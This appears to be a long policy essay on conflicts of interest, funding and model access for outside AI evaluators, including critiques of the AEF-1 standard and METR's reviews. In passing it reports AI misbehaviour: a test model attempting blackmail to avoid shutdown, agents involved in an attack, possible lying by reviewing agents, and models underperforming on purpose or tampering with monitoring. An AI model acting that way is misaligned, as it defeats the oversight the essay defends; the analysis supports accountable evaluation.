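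Gujarat later adopted only part of the scheme, which is a warning to anyone who wants to copy it. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which had funded the study, the state introduced random assignment and set fees for its auditors in January 2015. By 2019 it still had no on-site re-checks, the part of the scheme most likely to catch a false report, and its own officials were scrutinising the reports. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the suggestions "which were practicable". 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission.

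### Credit ratings and drug trials

Rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than Gujarat's auditors do, because they are a few professional firms making difficult judgements about clients whose business they want to keep. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans and other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences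 between the teams or agencies may explain part of the results.

There is much more evidence on drug trials. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers comparing studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked, and their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers' usual checks for flaws in a study's method could not explain the bias. A sponsor can, for example, test its drug against a weak rival in an otherwise faultless trial. This is troubling for AI evaluation, where many proposals rely on better reporting of methods.

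Some of the gap in drug research may be innocent, because companies prefer to fund trials of drugs they expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among highly cited trials with industry funding, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies had chosen to back the products in both groups, which makes the innocent explanation slightly less convincing. But they may also seek partners when a trial seems risky, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

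### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI evaluation has the same incentive as Gujarat's old system, because a developer usually picks its own evaluator. The evidence from Gujarat also weakens the argument that professional reputation will keep evaluators honest, because some firms reported differently under the two systems even though their reputation was the same at every plant.

The effect in Gujarat probably wouldn't be as large for AI evaluators, so it would be wrong to promise that a central fund would cut misleading AI evaluations by 80%. Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented many of their readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. METR and Redwood published serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system after working inside the company. If payment biases AI evaluators, it is more likely to do so as it seems to bias credit ratings, through many small judgements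 that each look reasonable.

The Gujarat system would also be hard to reproduce. Random assignment works best when any auditor can do any job, and 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer evaluators are available for any one job in AI, because they specialise. An expert in biological weapons, for example, is little help in reviewing how a company monitors its agents.

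Re-checks need a measurement that a second person can repeat. Someone can sample the same chimney ten days later, and a second evaluator could rerun a hacking test if the developer kept the same version of the model available. A judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate is much harder to re-check, because two honest reviewers may disagree. Plants in Gujarat could also face closure if they failed to submit an audit, but most AI companies admit outside evaluators by choice, so a company could refuse an assigned evaluator it disliked.

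### Donors with ties to AI companies

An evaluator funded by philanthropy takes no fee from the company it reviews, but Bak-Coleman argues that the conflict of interest has only moved back to the donors. In November 2026 he published an interactive map of the links between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. In his summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

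Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". He also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the field. The test in that policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks the donor ties may well fail it.

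His claim about investors holds at least partly for METR. METR's named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named both men as investors when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021, and METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports. METR's public list does not give the size of each donation, and either man may have sold his shares since 2021.

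METR began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. The claim that charities set up the evaluators is therefore too simple, at least for METR. Bak-Coleman exempts a few Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, from his general description. He also says that his map is not exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it.

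In its defence, METR says it has put several barriers between itself and the companies. It says it cannot accept donations from frontier AI company employees or at their direction, and it promises to disclose, in the reports they affect, any conflicts it cannot remove. The rule on employees was once looser. In her undated post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the level of senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR needs so much money because, to judge the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments, it has to hire people who could work for those companies and compete with their salaries. If evaluators turned away every donor with an investment in AI, some would probably have to take fees from the companies instead.

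It is also unclear which way donors would push evaluators. A donor who owns Anthropic shares might prefer lenient reports about the company. But METR published new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors simply protect the company. Many donors in this field give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may be more willing to fund evaluators who find serious dangers. They may also prefer research on loss of control to research on fraud or discrimination. Such influence would make an evaluator's warnings, rather than its reassurances, less informative, and fewer people would look for some harms.

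Bak-Coleman shows connections but does not show that a donor changed any report. His case is stronger on independence in appearance, which he emphasizes most. Still, a grant from one of many donors is a weaker tie than a fee, because the donor does not hire the evaluator to evaluate a particular model. Evaluators could make the ties easier to judge by publishing the amount of each large donation and limiting any one donor's share of their budget.

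### FrontierMath

Disclosure would have helped in an earlier dispute over funding. In November 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished math problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch publicly acknowledged only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known about the funding.

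The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch criticised it on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was genuine but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

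Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the test problems. But when readers saw the score in December, they took it as a result on an outside benchmark, not knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the answers. A disclosure rule would have let readers know this, but OpenAI would still have had access to the test, because its funding had also bought that access.

### Changing the paymaster

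Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In mid-2025 they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so two of the largest contributions would have exceeded METR's entire $71 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would rotate between companies.

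A pool breaks the link between one company's money and one evaluator's report. It does less to counter interests that all the companies share, such as a preference for easy tests. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money, which would give the industry a say in the fund's early rules. If contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but legislators would then have to decide who sits on the board. Rotation alone offers little protection, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed.

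A neutral body could also assign evaluators to companies, whoever provides the money, which goes further than licensing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which wants government to license evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence doesn't remove it. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who filed false readings, and the plants still chose their auditors from those certified. An assigning body would need the power to send a company an evaluator the company did not want.

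Whoever appointed the board of such a body would control it. The companies it was supposed to oversee might capture it and make it serve their interests. It might also make poor assignments through ignorance, or find only one or two qualified candidates for a given subject. Perhaps the most likely failure is the one that happened in Gujarat, where officials kept the parts of the scheme that were easy to administer and put off the re-checks.

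Governments could pay instead, either by employing evaluators or by giving grants to outside ones. Public funding frees an evaluator from depending on companies and wealthy donors for money, but ministers and legislators then control the budget. They may want good news about a national champion, or cut the grant after an election. Multi-year grants from more than one government would make such pressure harder to apply.

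In theory, insurers are the best parties to pay evaluators, because an insurer that covers a company's damages loses money when an evaluator misses a danger. This arrangement rewards accuracy, as the bonuses in Gujarat did. The first TÜV, which both inspected and insured boilers, is a precedent. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer much lower premiums to companies that undergo credible evaluations, but they admit that this will be difficult because the harms from AI, unlike those from a car accident, could be global.

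Insurers learned to price boiler risks from many explosions, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters. A policy also has an upper limit, and an insurer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond it. Unless the law makes developers liable, insurers will never have to pay for much of the harm to other people. Insurers also compete for customers, so one that accepted a lenient evaluator might win business from stricter rivals. Insurers are better suited to frequent, limited losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than to the catastrophes that worry most frontier evaluators.

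A compulsory pool comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, provided that a body outside the companies' control assigns the evaluators and part of the money pays for re-checks. The pool could also replace the free tokens by buying access to public models at the ordinary price. It could not buy access to an unreleased model this way, because such a model has no ordinary price and only its developer can supply it.

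## Personal and ownership ties

Even if a central fund paid evaluators, their staff could still have personal ties to developers through past jobs, jobs they hope to get, or marriage. A developer can also own part of an evaluation firm, which ties everyone at the firm to that developer, including staff with no personal connection to it.

### The ties and the usual remedies

Older professions deal with such ties in four main ways. A person can disclose a tie so that readers can take it into account, withdraw from an evaluation because of a conflict (recusal), or sell the shares that cause one (divestment). The fourth way is a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which someone may not move between a company and a body that evaluates it, or may not help evaluate a former employer.

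| Tie | How it could bias a review | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the company under review or a rival | The evaluator's salary and prospects depend on an interested party | Recusal |
| Past job | Loyalty, a grudge, or having to judge one's own earlier work | Disclosure for some years; a cooling-off period before reviewing the former employer |
| Job offer or job talks | An unwelcome finding might cost the evaluator the job | Recusal once talks begin; a cooling-off period before taking the job |
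| Past consulting | As for a past job, though usually more weakly | Disclosure; recusal from judging work the consultant contributed to |
| Shares or options | The verdict may change their value | Divestment, or recusal while the holder cannot sell |
| Family and close friends | The wish to protect someone, or a shared household income | Recusal for a spouse's job or shares; disclosure for more distant ties |
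| Investment by a rival | Pressure to be harsh, or to pass on secrets | Disclosure of a small stake; divestment or a different evaluator if the rival has control |
| Shared beliefs | People may find what they expect to find | Mixed teams and checks on method, since nobody can sell a belief |

US law already treats some of these ties strictly. A federal official who is negotiating for a job with a company must generally stay out of matters that affect the company's finances. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked for the firm on the company's audit within the past year.

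Divestment is often difficult in AI. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Until then, it is safest to keep them off reviews of their former employer, and arguably of its rivals too.

Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, Transluce recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The rule also covers financial interests held through a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers. The policy does not list past jobs or talks about future jobs as automatic grounds for recusal. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce then chooses between recusal and closer supervision.

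Cooling-off periods have come up in the AI debate mainly as a way to protect trade secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests writing them into evaluators' contracts, along with staff vetting, because people working inside a company will see sensitive information. A clause with that purpose would naturally stop evaluators from moving to a rival. Unless it also covered the company under review, they could still take a job there, and an offer from that company is the one most likely to affect their verdict.

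### Five gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his map of donors in November 2026, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December with a list of what he considers its loopholes. He complains that almost all of its 39 references concern AI, and that AEF-1 does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest. He also contrasts its length with that of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) conflict policy, which is about one page.

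Bak-Coleman opens with an invented case. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that a harsh report would end his invitations, so he writes a kind one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

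**Past and future employment.** The checklist's question covers only jobs that evaluation staff hold at the company or its direct rivals during the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals use a longer period. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and the ICMJE's disclosure form covers 36 months.

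Bak-Coleman is right about the question, but an evaluator who hid a job offer would very probably breach the standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, even if they completed the checklist accurately. Section 2.3 of the standard also requires evaluators to publish and apply their own conflict-of-interest policy. The standard's weakness is that it leaves evaluators to decide whether a recent job or a pending offer is relevant, while PNAS gives authors a cutoff date. The journals' rules are not much stricter, since they mostly require disclosure, and an author who consulted for a drug company last year can still publish.

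**Control by competitors.** Section 2.2 does not cover control by rivals. Bak-Coleman compares it with the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules for panels that write treatment guidelines. Those rules count a tie to any company whose product competes with one under discussion. A panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. This is a better model for evaluators than a journal's rule because a guideline panel, like an evaluator, issues a verdict that others act on.

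**Family, friends and colleagues.** In the invented case, the shares belong to a sister, and Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is too lenient about such relationships. The ICMJE, by contrast, lists personal relationships among the interests that can create a conflict. AI safety is a small field, so requiring evaluators to name every friend at every developer would produce long lists that told readers little. A narrower rule could cover the evaluator's household, parents and siblings, and any close friend who worked on the model under review.

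**Future access.** An evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and the way the standard works supports him. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators use the standard to check whether one specific evaluation met minimum conditions, but the pressure comes from evaluations that have not happened yet. The paper draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers dependent on industry resources face pressure even when nobody censors them. Journal rules also help little, because the hope of an invitation, unlike a past payment, has no date or amount to declare.

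Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Forum members have different policies on such donors. METR says it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce accepts them and publishes the totals. In 2025, OpenAI employees gave 6% of its revenue and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unrestricted donations. This disclosure is unusually open, and it shows that people at the companies Transluce evaluates supplied more than a third of its income. Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the totals would exclude a former employee who kept her shares or an outside investor.

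Missing information of this kind is a reason to ask for more and does not itself show bias. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of the UN panel, which named its funders but gave no amounts and no declarations of its members' interests. The paper calls for itemised disclosure while stressing that the omission was "not evidence of capture".

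### The cases behind the critique

Bak-Coleman's most striking example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what might be the largest such offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because job talks are not employment.

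Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures for the job talks. The disclosure counts in METR's favour, but a reader who saw only the checklist would not have known about the talks, which supports his complaint about the checklist question. Under the rule for US officials, the evaluator would probably have had to step aside once the talks began. To judge how much the tie matters, readers need to know when the talks began, what the evaluator worked on, and whether a colleague without such a tie rechecked that work.

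The findings do not look like a favour to Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A doubling in the speed of progress might alarm regulators but delight investors, so it is hard to say which verdict a job candidate would have expected Anthropic to prefer.

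In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He can vouch for what Anthropic did but not for what an individual evaluator hoped for, which is the reason for disclosing job talks.

Two other examples involve past work for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered OpenAI among other companies and credits him under evaluations and infrastructure. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour on mental health. Neither man concealed the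 earlier work, which appears on their public pages, and Bak-Coleman does not claim that it impaired their judgement. A 48-month rule would still have required each report to disclose the tie to its readers. Hewitt's case also comes close to what auditors call self-review, since he helped to evaluate a model after contributing to its developer's own safety work, but the overlap is weaker because persuasion and mental health are different subjects.

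*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators in another METR project, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If a rule also covered a spouse's pending appointments, its application here would depend on when his talks with OpenAI started. Under Transluce's policy, staff would have to report a spouse's current board seat, but an unpaid seat might not lead to automatic recusal because the policy's rule on spouses concerns financial interests.

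Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would allow it to continue its work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so Goodfire gains nothing directly from an unflattering report on OpenAI. It could gain if it owned Anthropic shares, because their value might rise when a rival did badly. The more likely risks are that Anthropic has a say in how Goodfire is run, or that Goodfire wants more money or work from Anthropic. OpenAI may also worry about its secrets, though the investment was public before OpenAI chose Goodfire. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets no percentage at which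 a frontier company's shareholding becomes ownership. A small stake with no board seat probably complies. Goodfire could settle most of the question by publishing the size of the stake and any rights that come with it.

### The charge of leaning toward alarm

Critics of evaluators' ties to effective altruism worry that people who entered the field because they fear an AI catastrophe will tend to find signs of one. Curi reports that these critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for being close to both the movement and the companies they would oversee.

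The best evidence for it is about research methods. In a July 2025 paper, UK AISI criticised many tests of scheming, in which researchers check whether a model secretly works against its users or developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, UK AISI found that many of the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and drew exaggerated conclusions. It compared them with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when excited researchers read too much into chimpanzees' signs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the paper as proof that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines".

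In one of the disputed studies, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, then closed off the model's other options until it tried blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risk. Researchers who defend such work say it shows what a model can do in particular circumstances but doesn't prove that it would do so in ordinary use. That purpose is reasonable, but people who read only the headline will think the study showed more than that.

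Poor methods can exaggerate a danger whatever the researcher believes, so these flaws do not show that effective altruism caused the alarm. The flaws are also not limited to outside evaluators, since a developer's own staff designed the blackmail test. UK AISI, which published the criticism, is itself an evaluator with a strong interest in AI risk.

METR's record doesn't fit neatly with the charge that it is eager to please Anthropic or the charge that it is determined to raise the alarm. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about overall risk because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Six months later, METR agreed with the company that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

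Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI will probably end in disaster, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the researchers did not simply confirm a belief they already held. But this account is secondhand, and Mowshowitz shares their concern about catastrophe.

Both charges could be true. Someone might fear AI in general but still trust the people at Anthropic, many of whom move in the same circles. That person might report that AI progress is alarmingly fast and that Anthropic's present models are safe enough. METR's November verdict fits that description, but METR would have reached the same verdict if it had simply read the evidence correctly, and it's impossible to tell from a single report which explanation is right.

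A better test would be to give the same transcripts and records, with the developer's identity hidden, to reviewers with company ties, reviewers with ties to effective altruism, and reviewers with neither. A consistent gap between the groups would be evidence of bias. Evaluators could also record their predictions before starting work, so that others could check across many reports whether their errors ran mostly in one direction. Comparing evaluators who later joined a company they had reviewed with colleagues who did not would test whether job prospects bias evaluations, although the numbers are still too small for much confidence.

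Until someone runs such tests, belief is a poor reason for recusal. Sceptics of AI risk have beliefs too, and nearly everyone who knows the subject has an opinion, although the ICMJE lists intellectual beliefs among possible conflicts. A team that includes both sceptics and people who believe the risk is serious, and publishes its disagreements, would give readers more information than a declaration of membership. METR reported some internal disagreement about Anthropic's acceleration, according to NDTV.

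### Whether anyone else could do the work

AI companies and safety officials defended the current ties to Axios, saying that the research community has always been "small and close-knit" and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

The argument is fairly strong for reviews inside a company. METR's November assessment depended on internal benchmark scores and interviews with researchers, and someone who has trained frontier models is more likely to notice when a record is missing or an explanation makes no sense. Teams have also been tiny. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee conducted the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, and spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. When a team has one member, recusal means finding a replacement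 or cancelling the review. But a team can also be small because money or access is limited, and METR has much more money now than it did then.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of evaluation. A biologist who has never trained a model can still judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Experimental psychologists are routinely trained to use the control conditions and clear hypotheses that UK AISI found missing. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge who has long worked on evaluation, told Transformer that the field is in disarray mostly because some people ignore "the lessons from the past". The head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, complained to Axios that many tests omit basics such as how much a model's answers vary with the prompt. Some of the skills the field lacks are therefore easier to find outside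 the AI companies.

Even a real shortage of experts is a better reason to hire former company staff than to let them judge their former employer. A hiring ban would deprive every review of their knowledge, whereas limiting their role would affect only some reviews. A researcher who left OpenAI could lead a review of Google if she had sold her OpenAI shares, and she could explain OpenAI's training systems to the colleagues reviewing it. Colleagues without ties to OpenAI would score the results and decide the verdict. The cardiology panels similarly let members with conflicts of interest speak but not vote.

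Someone with a tie to the company might help build the tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues treat developing an evaluation and conducting it as separate jobs, though they warn that the boundary is sometimes blurred. Whoever writes the tasks can make them easy without meaning to, so someone with no tie to the company should check them before testing starts.

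A person with a direct tie to the company, such as a current job, shares or ongoing talks about a job there, should stay out of the review entirely if anyone else can do the work. If nobody else can, the evaluator could use the conflicted specialist only for the part that requires their expertise, have a second person recheck that part, and disclose the conflict and the recheck beside the finding.

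## Access, and the power to withdraw it

An evaluator with no ties to a developer still needs the developer's cooperation to see most of what matters. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, its training records or the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. The developer therefore has a large influence on what an evaluator can find out, and it can also decide not to invite the evaluator back.

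### From public queries to the inside of a model

An evaluator with access only to the public product can test how the product behaves, which may differ from what the underlying model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's safety filters can hide a dangerous ability, and that query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. Testing the public product also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

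Before release, a company can offer black-box access, where evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. It may add the model's written reasoning, a switch that turns off the safety filters, and a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. These extras help evaluators tell a model that cannot do something from one that will not. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because nobody can try every prompt and a better one might have worked.

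With grey-box access, evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings and can alter the model to a limited extent. They might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each token. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, but an evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box evaluators may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do.

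White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's whole computation, including its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients that developers use to train it. Evaluators can then look for internal signs that a model is lying or underperforming on purpose. They can do this through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In research on open models, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. However, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire covers the analysis of model internals.

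Charnock and colleagues combine these depths of access with information and time to define three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access with minimal information. Evaluators get at least 20 business days, the model's standing instructions, a list of its safety measures, the dangerous topics covered in its training data, and the company's own statements about its internal tests. This level might suit a minor update.
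- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, such as a detailed account of how the company ran its tests. The minimum time is the same. It might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, including a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports and transcripts, for more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

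The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Company records help evaluators choose and interpret their tests. Training records indicate which dangerous subjects a model may have learned, and transcripts of internal tests can show whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the test was badly designed. A company's assurance about its results is much less useful than the records themselves. In one earlier evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but METR could not check this without seeing them. Records cannot replace access to the model, however. Even an evaluator who has read the entire training dataset may be unable to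 find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, by prompting alone.

Companies have some reason to worry about trade secrets, since a skilled outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think that controls used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, can reduce this risk, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

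### Assurance about a whole company

Even deep access to a model reveals little about whether the company follows its own safety rules, so evaluators need decision records and interviews to check this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits that cover the company as well as its models. The levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

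| Level | Time and typical access | What auditors can detect | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need sophisticated prompting; anything the company hides on purpose |
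| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision and incident records, interviews across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
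| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Interviews become more important as the level rises. At AAL-1, auditors use them mostly to learn who is responsible for what. At AAL-2, auditors use them to check whether staff follow the policies. A release record might show that a committee approved a model, while its members might admit in an interview that they had only an hour to read the test results. Auditors would learn this only from employees who felt free to speak.

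Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. With "very high uncertainty", they estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from demand for deeper audits. But by using the scale, such organisations also commit to admitting how little a cheap audit can find.

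The two scales do not match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to compute log-probabilities, at AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. An evaluator who reports a level should therefore also list what the company provided.

### Two reviews inside OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack by answering seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000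 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The team read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request each dataset. It also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The agreement excluded from the investigation the company's safeguards, any wider pattern of incidents, and how the behaviour arose in training. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks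 or months, as The Decoder reported.

The team's check for missing evidence is worth copying. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator who depends on a company for records can therefore still test whether they are complete if two sets of records should match.

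The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so the team relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR said it could not rule out that these agents had lied or presented a misleading picture. The speed of the work also depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's usage limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

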